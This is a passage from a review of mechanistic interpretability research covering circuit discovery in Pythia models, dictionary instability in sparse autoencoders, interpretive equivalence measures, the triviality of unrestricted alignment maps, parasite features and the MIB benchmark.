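Results from toy networks don't show whether language models have the same problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a public collection of text. The five models have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

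The task was to copy a word. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more, and then the first five again, and the model had to supply the sixth. Because the task was the same whatever the words were, the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training text. They used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed all four in their natural proportions.

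To find the circuits they used ACDC, an automatic method that treats a model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs joined by edges. It needs a corrupted version of each prompt, which here replaced the repeated words with random ones. ACDC patches each edge in turn with its value from the corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if

KL(p, q) < τ,

where p is the full model's probabilities for the next word, q is the probabilities with that edge and all the deleted ones corrupted, KL measures how far apart they are, and τ is a chosen threshold. With five models, five conditions and three sets of words for each, the researchers obtained 75 circuits. In the largest model, the circuits kept an average of 2.8 per cent of the edges.

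The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges. Overlap here is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference is small, but a similar one appeared in every model, and each was too consistent to be chance. Rarer words also tended to give larger circuits in all but the smallest model. Taken alone, these results could easily suggest that language models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

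Makou and colleagues tested this conclusion by taking the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges found in only one. If the extra edges did something special for rare words, they should help much more with rare words than with common ones. The researchers defined

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own condition.

In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. The same number of random edges added only 1 point. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 81 to 97 per cent, so edges that appeared specific to one band also helped with the others.

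Circuits from the same band varied almost as much. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted for a given band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the word sets used to find the others.

Redundancy could produce this result. Suppose a model can send an answer along either of two routes. Corrupting the first changes nothing because the second still works, so ACDC deletes the first. Corrupting the second would then break the model, so ACDC keeps it. If the prompts are worded so that the first route seems slightly more important, ACDC may keep that one instead. The two circuits would differ even though the model does the same thing each time, and neither would show that the model has two routes.

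### Are the circuits really interchangeable?

To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue indicating which to follow. Under one rule the model copies a word from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and uses a memorised table. In six models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. Transfer efficiency between them was about −6 per cent, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the high transfer between frequency bands much more convincing.

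A second task supported the main result. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a noun of the opposite number came in between. Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent across the three bands in which the researchers could match noun lengths. Only one of the five models did significantly better on a circuit's own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

However, the individual circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers think this is because the rare-word circuits are larger. That is plausible, because on the grammar task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the gap was reversed in four of the five models. The best evidence for one mechanism comes from the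 edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, adding these to the common edges recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the common edges alone had lost.

The researchers also ran interchange interventions between bands, swapping the activations at the end of the prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 per cent of the time at the best layer, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within them. But the best layer was in the last quarter of each model. By then the activations may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had reached the two answers in different ways.

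Scoring methods can make a circuit look more complete than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including those the search deleted. In the largest model, scoring the common edges this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points.

Makou and colleagues present their study as evidence that the problem found in toy networks persists in language models. This is true of circuits, but they did not look for rival algorithms. The accounts of the XOR network conflicted over what its neurons compute, while the Pythia circuits seem to be partial descriptions of a single copying procedure. A network can therefore have many valid circuits without having many algorithms. The study also compared connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences in the features those components carry.

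### Features that depend on the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting values contain different features. In the same year, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and argued that they do not converge on one basic list of features.

A small example shows why both can happen. Suppose a layer represents objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Each colour and each shape has its own direction, all six directions are perpendicular, and the activation for a red square is the sum of the "red" and "square" directions. Suppose also that dictionary directions must have length 1, and that training penalises the sum of the active features' strengths.

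A dictionary with six entries can list the three colours and three shapes. A red square activates two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine entries can list every combination of colour and shape. A red square activates one feature at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. The second has the lower penalty, but its entries don't show that red squares and red circles share a colour.

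A dictionary with seven entries could list the three colours and three shapes and use the seventh entry for one combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, the penalty is the same whichever one gets the entry. The random numbers at the start of training might then determine whether the network appears to have a special feature for red squares or for blue circles.

For circuits, Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Researchers could do the same with dictionaries, which would remove the arbitrary seventh entry. But every run with nine entries might find the same nine combinations, even if the rest of the network uses colour and shape separately. Researchers would still need interventions to find out whether the network uses the combinations, because agreement between runs shows only that the training method consistently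 finds them.

### Two extremes of detail

The number of explanations a network has also depends on the level of detail, which researchers set when they choose the variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, describes the two extremes. At one, the explanation has a single variable whose mechanism is the entire network. At the other, every neuron is a variable, and the mechanisms are simple operations such as multiplying and adding.

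The single-variable explanation is always correct but never informative. On inputs of 0 and 1, it would be the same for the equality network and for a network that counts 1s. An explanation with one variable per neuron is too detailed. Changing the weight 0.99 in the equality network's last step to 0.98 would change this explanation but none of the sixteen answers.

Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers must choose a level of detail before comparing networks. They prove that the explanations of any two networks with the same outputs match at the single-variable level. If a match at any one level were enough, all networks with the same outputs would therefore count as running the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva call an explanation at a chosen level an "interpretation", and accept that one network will have different interpretations at different levels.

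### Comparing what explanations allow

Sun and Toneva accept that many circuits can fit one interpretation and many interpretations can fit one circuit. Comparing a single circuit with a single interpretation therefore shows little, and they instead compare interpretations by their sets of implementations. An implementation of an interpretation is any configuration of a given architecture that the interpretation describes correctly, to within a chosen error. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For example, "A and B are not both True" and "at least one of A and B is False" are equivalent because any network that fits one also fits the other.

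To allow for near misses, they measure the distance between two implementations by how much their internal values differ on the task's inputs. They then define two quantities:

- Interpretive equivalence, d_interp, is the distance between two sets of implementations. For each implementation in either set, find the nearest one in the other set. The largest of these distances is d_interp.
- Interpretive compression, κ, is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

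Suppose each implementation has only one internal value. The implementations of one interpretation have the values 0, 1 and 2, and those of another have 1, 2 and 6. Every value in the first set is within 1 of a value in the second, but the 6 in the second set is 4 away from the nearest value in the first, so d_interp is 4. The compression is 2 for the first interpretation and 5 for the second.

Compression (κ) measures how much an interpretation leaves unspecified about the network that implements it. If every neuron is a variable and only one alignment map is allowed, the interpretation has exactly one implementation and κ is zero. If a single variable represents the whole network and any alignment map is allowed, every network that gives the right answers is an implementation and κ is at its maximum. A shorter explanation is usually easier to understand, but it fits more networks and so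 gives less information about any one of them.

### What representations can reveal about interpretations

Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva try to estimate the distance from something they can measure. For two networks, d_repr is the error left after finding the best linear map from one network's activations to the other's, taking whichever direction is worse. The map may rotate or shrink the activations but not stretch them. The first of the paper's two main bounds is

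d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

Here Δ bounds the difference between the networks' outputs. Each δ bounds the error of a linear map from a network's activations to its outputs, or from its outputs to its activations. The term ω bounds how much of the difference between implementations the activations don't capture.

The bound adds the limits on three distances. Any two implementations of the first interpretation are at most κ₁ apart, and any two of the second are at most κ₂ apart. The remaining terms limit the distance from some implementation of the first to some implementation of the second. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 1, the bound is at least 2, even for networks with identical representations. Similar representations are therefore strong evidence of similar interpretations only when all implementations of each interpretation are close to one another.

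The second bound runs the other way. If d_interp is less than ε, then

ε ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) ÷ (Lip + 1),

where Lip is the most that the representations can change for each unit of change in the circuit. The idea is that very different representations should rule out similar interpretations. But a lemma in the paper's appendix states that, under the same assumptions, d_repr is never greater than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The top of the fraction can then never be positive, and the bound says only that a distance is not negative. Sun and Toneva describe their two bounds as necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence. As they stand, the bounds support much less than that, so the case for the method depends mainly on its experiments.

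### Testing for equivalence without an explanation

The experiments compare two networks using a score called congruity, which can be computed without knowing either network's algorithm. A researcher makes altered copies of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. These copies should have the same interpretation as the original. The researcher then checks whether each network's representations are closer to those of its own copies or to those of the other network.

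If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own copy about half the time. If they don't, its own copy should almost always be closer. With n rounds of two comparisons each, and s comparisons in which a network is closer to its own copy,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If 12 favour the network's own copy, congruity is 1 − |1.2 − 1| = 0.8. If 19 do, it is 0.1.

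Sun and Toneva first tried the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, then check it, for example by seeing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeats, for example by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list. They built a transformer for each algorithm and trained 100 varied versions of it, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

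Congruity was high between versions of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those and the other two algorithms. The score therefore separated the algorithms and reflected that some are more alike than others. However, the researchers made the versions by training networks to respond to interventions as the original transformer did. This may have made their representations more alike than those of networks that learned the same algorithm independently.

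They then tested the method on ordinary language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit to produce "Mary", and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. The congruity scores were consistent with these findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study this behaviour in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

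This result has another possible explanation. Models in one family have similar architectures and training, so their representations may be alike whatever algorithms they use. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need models from one family that solve a task differently, or models from different families that solve it in the same way. Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain why two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

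### What the comparison recovers and what it assumes

Two research teams that describe a network differently have no real disagreement if their descriptions allow the same implementations. The approach therefore partly restores the idea of a single correct explanation, which the XOR results seemed to rule out. "The network's algorithm" could mean a class of equivalent descriptions, and researchers could ask whether two networks belong to the same class without writing out any of the descriptions.

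A congruity score cannot identify which class a network belongs to. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone does not provide an interpretation. If two networks have the same thousand conflicting explanations, a perfect congruity score would not rule out any of them.

The method also depends on restricting the alignment maps, because Sutter and colleagues' result about unrestricted maps applies here too. In the experiments, the researcher doesn't specify these restrictions directly, but decides which changes to a network preserve its interpretation. That decision sets the level of detail. If the allowed changes are too drastic, the changed copies may no longer share the original's interpretation, and the score will measure something else.

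Sun and Toneva identify unimportant components by testing them one at a time, which can fail when a model has two routes to the same answer. Each route will seem unimportant because the other still works, but changing both could break the procedure that the altered copy is supposed to preserve.

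## How flexible may the mapping from network to algorithm be?

Most searches for an algorithm inside a network use distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates activations to translate them into the algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and a more flexible translation might be needed if networks store some information non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if researchers allow every reversible translation, then under a few assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, so the method can no longer distinguish between algorithms.

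### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be written as a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer gives two different inputs exactly the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
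- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct. But the hand-built equality network breaks the second assumption, because an input of four 0s and an input of four 1s put its first layer in the same state. So no map, however complicated, can align that layer with a count of the 1s.

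The alignment map only has to be reversible, and the proof builds one layer by layer:

1. The activation patterns that can occur at a layer can also be listed. There are far more real numbers than items on any list, so the map can translate each pattern into new numbers, every one of which identifies the whole pattern.
2. The pattern identifies the input. The researcher reserves one of the new numbers for each variable and uses a lookup table to find the variable's value for that input.
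3. A swap combines numbers from different runs. The combination usually never occurs in an ordinary run, but it contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap.
4. The map is still free to translate this combination back into any unused activations. The proof chooses activations that make the network give the algorithm's output. There are always enough of them to give every combination its own, which keeps the map reversible.

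For example, suppose a network solves the equality task on inputs of 0 and 1 and keeps all sixteen inputs distinct. A researcher wants to show that it counts the 1s and checks whether the total is even. Read as binary numbers, (0, 0, 0, 1) is input 1 and (0, 0, 1, 1) is input 3. The map translates their activations into (1, 1) and (3, 3), where the first number is used only to look up the count in the table. Swapping the first number from input 3 into the run on input 1 gives (3, 1). The table lists two 1s for input 3, and two is even, so the algorithm outputs True. The map translates (3, 1) back into activations for which the network also answers True. The same method works for all 256 combinations of base and source, so the network passes every test without counting the 1s.

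The algorithm's answers are in the map. The network contributes only a distinct state for each input and a way to produce each output.

### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiments using reversible neural networks as more flexible maps. They made these networks more powerful by adding or widening layers.

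In a three-layer network trained on an equality task, linear maps gave the familiar result that the two comparisons are easy to find in the early layers and much harder in the third. With the flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to 100 per cent in every layer.

They then tried untrained networks with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most powerful maps still reached an IIA above 80 per cent for the algorithm with both comparisons. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random network does not solve the task.

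The language-model experiments used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn this task, but Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect alignments for versions of all four with random weights.

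The flexibility needed fell as the largest model trained:

| Alignment map | When it matches the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Eight layers | Throughout training, including at the start |
| Four layers | Most of training, with a dip around step 1,000 |
| One or two layers | Only later in training |
| Linear | Approximately, and only in the fully trained model |

The model itself starts to succeed at the task around step 3,000. Training therefore seems to put the information into a form that simpler maps can use. A researcher who tried only the eight-layer map would miss this change.

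Even the flexible maps failed to match one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object into a variable and calculates everything else afterwards. IIA stayed near 50 per cent on new examples and never exceeded 55 per cent on a training set of 1.28 million examples. With only 1,000 training examples, the map reached more than 99 per cent on those same examples. It could apparently memorise a small table of the kind used in the proof, but not a large one. In their reply to this work, Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard such maps are to learn. Their point holds for this algorithm, but the other two were quite easy to match.

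### Random features that are easy to describe

Sparse autoencoders can be used without proposing an algorithm, but they too can look successful on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

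Researchers scored the dictionaries by having a language model describe a feature from passages that activated it. They then gave a language model the description and more passages with certain words marked, and asked it to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the dictionaries reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The gap was wider in small models, where random versions scored lower.

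Features in a random transformer can be easy to describe because the network still gives each word its own vector, and later layers preserve much of the difference between words. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is very easy to describe, even if the network does nothing with it. When Heap and colleagues gave words a new random vector every time they appeared, the descriptions were little better than guesses.

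Another measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests they were more abstract, while those in random models kept responding to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores can't show whether a feature comes from something the network learned, not that dictionaries find nothing in trained models.

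### The dilemma

Researchers face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing about the network from a successful alignment.

Some small networks clearly store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a size along that direction. If the sizes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the symbol A comes first and third, the network stores 1.01 along A's direction. Both positions can be recovered from that number, but because they share a direction, no linear swap can change the third symbol without affecting the first.

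It is less certain whether large language models do this. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. The curve that Claude uses to count characters isn't a counterexample, because it lies within a few dimensions that researchers could swap together using a linear map. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which we would expect to find linear representations.

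The cost of unrestricted maps is clearest when the right answer is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three comparisons, E₁, E₂ and E₃, and two equivalent procedures:

(E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃),

E₂ and (E₁ or E₃).

They trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the first procedure in particular neurons, and another to do the same for the second. With linear maps, the right procedure matched each network perfectly, while the wrong one reached only about 75 per cent in one network and 65 per cent in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost completely disappeared.

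### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers met the same difficulty earlier, when Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) objected that mappings from physical systems to computations are too easy to find, even for a rock. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₄, while a simple machine alternates between A and B. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. With similar definitions for longer sequences, the rock would run any program of this kind.

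A natural reply is that a computer does more than pass through a sequence of states, because it would also have behaved correctly if its input or state had been different. Defenders of Putnam's argument can answer that even these counterfactuals can be mapped if people are free to define states however they like, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains.

Chalmers replies that each component of a computation must match a separate part of the physical system, and that these parts must have the same causal relations as the components. This rules out the rock, because its "states" are labels for the whole rock rather than for separate parts.

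Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, because causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's requirements. The network has real causes and effects, the test covers what would happen under interventions, and each variable has its own part. But these parts are separate only after the translation, because each of the new numbers in the proof depends on the whole layer. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts rules out much less if someone can choose the parts after seeing which computation they have to match.

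The theorem is weaker than Putnam's claim in one way. It covers only algorithms for a task that the network already solves, so it doesn't imply that a network that tests for equality also implements a chess program.

Geiger and colleagues could have restricted the definition, for example to "natural" mappings or to states that some independent theory counts as representations. They point out that either restriction would have to rest on something other than control, since even a contrived mapping provides control. They instead keep their minimal definition and use predictions about new inputs to separate good explanations from bad ones. This is consistent, but someone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses still has to say which mappings make for good explanations.

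### Pathways a network does not use

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and they correctly identified the procedure in the networks where researchers already knew it. There is also reason to expect them to work, because later layers begin by taking weighted sums and can easily use information in linear form. But researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether even linear swaps can create the behaviour they are supposed to reveal.

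Makelov and colleagues described how this could happen. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, but no later layer reads it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher who swaps activations along the diagonal between the two, from (1, 0) into (−1, 0), gets (0, 1). The output changes because the swap has used the unread number to switch on a dormant pathway, but the diagonal looks like the place where the network stores the difference between the inputs. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

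Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several of the researchers who developed DAS, replied that using an unread direction doesn't prove that a result is an illusion. Suppose earlier layers write the difference as (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and later layers again read only the second number. Half of the diagonal is still unread, but the diagonal is now exactly where the network stores the information, and a swap along it gives (1, 1), a state that occurs naturally.

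Both sides are partly right, since the same direction is misleading in one of these networks and correct in the other. The networks differ in whether the second number normally varies with the input. A researcher can check this but cannot infer it from a high IIA.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a related problem that this check can miss. The paper calls a direction discriminative if it separates two kinds of input, and steering if moving along it changes the output. A linear map can combine a discriminative direction and a steering direction into a "parasite feature", even if the network never connects them.

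Their thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model. The neuron has value −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no other neuron uses it. The model also has a direction for grammatical number, and outputs "are" if the value along it is above 0. Suppose that value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", so the combined values are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Replacing the man's component along the diagonal with the woman's gives (0, 0.5), so the model now continues "the man" with "are". The model therefore appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the added neuron does nothing. Unlike the dormant pathway, the number direction is in use whenever a subject is plural.

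An invertible linear map can provably create such a feature whenever suitable discriminative and steering directions exist and the two kinds of input are far enough apart. Under stricter assumptions, a rotation can too.

They also found parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These maps rotate all the activations and then apply any invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they were enough to make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. No linguist would propose this rule, so the result is harmless, but it shows that it takes little flexibility to produce a parasite feature.

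The more worrying example is a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, which records whether an addition carries a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 carries, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the carry value from the second sum into the first should give 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

To find out what the map was doing, they moved activations to many different points in the two coordinates. One diagonal separated sums that carry from sums that do not, while the output changed along the other diagonal. The two directions lined up for subject-verb agreement, where they had good reason to believe the feature was real. When they removed the two coordinates from the addition model, its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it barely needs them to add. The researchers acknowledge that models can sometimes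 compensate for missing parts, but the two checks together are strong evidence that the two coordinates were not the model's own carry variable.

Requiring the map to be linear is therefore useful but not sufficient. Allowing only rotations did rule out the carry variable that looser maps had let through, which counts in favour of that restriction. But it could just as easily rule out real features that need some stretching.

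### A limit on complexity

Researchers could instead allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results make this attractive, because simple maps succeeded only after the model had learned something.

Probing researchers spent years on the same problem, and Sutter and colleagues review several of their solutions. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise, others plotted accuracy against complexity, and others used description length. None of these methods settled how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated probe, and the same question arises with alignment maps. If a linear map reaches 90 per cent accuracy and a two-layer map reaches 98, the network may store the variable in a mildly non-linear form, or the map's second layer may be doing part of the calculation.

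A fixed limit would also be hard to choose. An eight-layer map is too powerful for the task with Juana and Kristi, since it succeeds even on random models. But even a ten-layer map fails for the equality algorithm that copies the first object. How much a map can do by itself depends on the task, the algorithm and the information the network preserves.

Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that linear maps track the Pythia model best, because their IIA rises roughly as the model learns the task, but they admit they cannot make this a formal argument. In some cases, a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may have supplied part of the solution.

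### New inputs and new interventions

A lookup table should fail on inputs that are not in it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on their largest Pythia model by using different names for training and testing. The flexible maps then failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where linear maps also did reasonably well. This is the study's clearest experimental separation between a trained and a random language model.

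The result depends on what is new about the test inputs. In the main experiment, the test sentences were also absent from the training set, but they used familiar names, and the random models passed. Inputs that are too similar can also hide a wrong explanation of a very simple network. Suppose a network copies its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are always the same, the explanation that the network copies its second input will pass until someone tests a pair that differs.

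Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but a misleading map that has learned to do the task itself will pass even a good test. In the equality experiments, IIA exceeded 80 per cent for random networks tested on newly generated objects, presumably because the map had learned something general about how to compare objects from the information that the network preserved. The parasite features also worked on prompts kept out of training.

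Researchers can vary the interventions as well as the inputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes changing several variables at once, which can expose interactions that single changes miss. It also requires each variable to have its own group of parts, and penalises mappings that omit a real causal influence. The paper presents these measures as partial protection against contrived mappings. The experiments on random equality networks support the view that the protection is partial, because a third of their interventions already changed both comparisons together.

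### Keeping variables in separate blocks

Causal representation learning offers a different kind of restriction. Researchers in this field study when data are enough to recover the hidden factors that produced them. They often find that a method can recover a factor as a block of several coordinates but can't determine the individual coordinates within the block. For example, two models might both represent an object's position with two numbers but use different axes.

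In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study abstractions in which each variable of an algorithm corresponds to one block of a representation. They prove that a reversible change of representation preserves all such abstractions if it rearranges information only within each block, even non-linearly, and then at most moves coordinates to new positions. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction.

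A case with two coordinates shows what goes wrong when blocks mix. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let each stand for a variable of its own. Now replace them with

y₁ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0; y₂ = x₂.

The new representation loses no information, since x₁ is 1 exactly when y₁ and y₂ differ. But no single variable encodes x₁ anymore, so to force x₁ to 0, an experimenter has to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁. An intervention on one variable should set it to a constant, and here it depends on the value of another.

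This condition applies to the proof by Sutter and colleagues, whose map makes every new coordinate depend on the whole layer. Researchers who had fixed several blocks beforehand could reject that map because it mixes the blocks, without ruling out non-linear maps in general. This is useful because a network could store a variable in a curved or otherwise complicated form and still keep it separate from the others.

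However, the restriction depends on already having the right blocks, and the theorem doesn't identify them. Other results do identify them, but only under particular assumptions, such as that an image is the sum of separate contributions from each block. Zaghw and colleagues tested their approach on small synthetic data, where they could transfer interventions between independently trained models with roughly the intended effects. Whether a language model's activations satisfy comparable assumptions has to be tested separately.

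## The tests a unifying account would have to pass

An alignment map can keep its variables in separate blocks and still support a wrong explanation, so researchers need other checks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that scores methods for finding circuits and causal variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work out what evidence each kind of claim needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their criteria from the philosophy of science, while Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask which explanations a computer could find in a reasonable time. Their demands and those of the researchers discussed earlier amount to nine tests:

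| Test | How researchers measure it | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How much of the network's behaviour the explanation reproduces, including when parts are missing | Mueller and colleagues |
| Use | Whether changing a representation changes the output as predicted | Geiger and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues |
| Failure on a random network | The score on a copy of the network with random weights | Heap and colleagues |
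| Prediction | Accuracy on new inputs and new interventions | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
| Uniqueness | Whether all explanations that fit the evidence are equivalent in a stated sense | Joshi and colleagues, Sun and Toneva |
| Brevity | Bits, number of connections or length of a proof | Gauderis and colleagues |
| Transfer | Whether an explanation of one model holds for another | Sun and Toneva |
| Feasible computation | How fast the search time grows with the network | Adolfi and colleagues |
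| Practical use | Success at a task, such as finding a hidden goal | Google DeepMind |

A unifying framework would have to produce explanations that pass these tests both for what a network represents and for the steps it takes.

### Measuring faithfulness

To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace the activations outside it with their values on a different prompt. They then measure m, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to the other prompt:

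faithfulness = (m of circuit − m of nothing) ÷ (m of whole model − m of nothing),

where "nothing" means the model with every part replaced. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1, because models often contain parts that work against the right answer and a circuit can leave these out. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both calculated across circuits of many sizes. The performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The model distance is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. A method whose circuits scored 1.5 at every size would have a high performance ratio of 1.5 but a poor model distance of 0.5. Someone who wants the network's full algorithm, including the parts that hurt its performance, needs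 the model distance.

Neither measure reliably reveals backup routes. If either part A or part B of a model is enough to produce an answer, a circuit containing only A looks perfectly faithful. But if an experimenter deletes A from both the model and the circuit, the model still produces the answer through B, while the circuit is empty.

Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a test of completeness in 2023 that catches this. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the difference

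|performance of the circuit without K − performance of the model without K|

should be small. The circuit containing only A fails when K is A, and adding B fixes it. B also passes their companion test of minimality, which requires each part to matter after the deletion of some set of the others. But a circuit with 50 parts has about a quadrillion such sets, so nobody can check them all.

### Results from the benchmark

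The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, has one track for circuits and one for causal variables. Both tracks include arithmetic, school science questions, multiple-choice questions about colours, and sentences in which a model has to supply the right name. The models are GPT-2 Small, three newer ones with up to 8 billion parameters, and one that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

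The direct way to find important connections is to patch each one separately, which takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using

estimated effect = change in activation × slope of m at the original activation.

This estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between the two inputs. If m = ReLU(x − 1) and x rises from 0 to 3, m rises by 2, but the slope at x = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points in between. At x = 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, which gives an estimate of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

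Attribution patching with integrated gradients was the best circuit method on average. In the largest model, its distance was 0.01 on the name task and 0.22 on the harder science questions, compared with 0.74 for random circuits on both. It did less well at recovering the known circuit. It ranked a real connection above one outside the circuit 71 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for a simpler version of attribution patching and 28 per cent for exact patching, which is worse than random scores. The researchers ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, and it can miss effects that depend on several connections because it tests each one alone. The known-circuit test used only one specially trained model, but it shows that a method can find circuits that behave like a network without being the best at finding the connections the network uses.

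The causal-variable track scores an alignment by its interchange intervention accuracy. DAS was the best method overall. Mueller and colleagues also used a single selection procedure to pick out the relevant neurons or sparse-autoencoder features for each variable. These are some of the averages across layers, in per cent:

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
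| Answer to a colour question, Gemma-2 | 95 | 84 | 73 |
| Position of the answer to an easier science question, Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Carried one in an addition, Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 |

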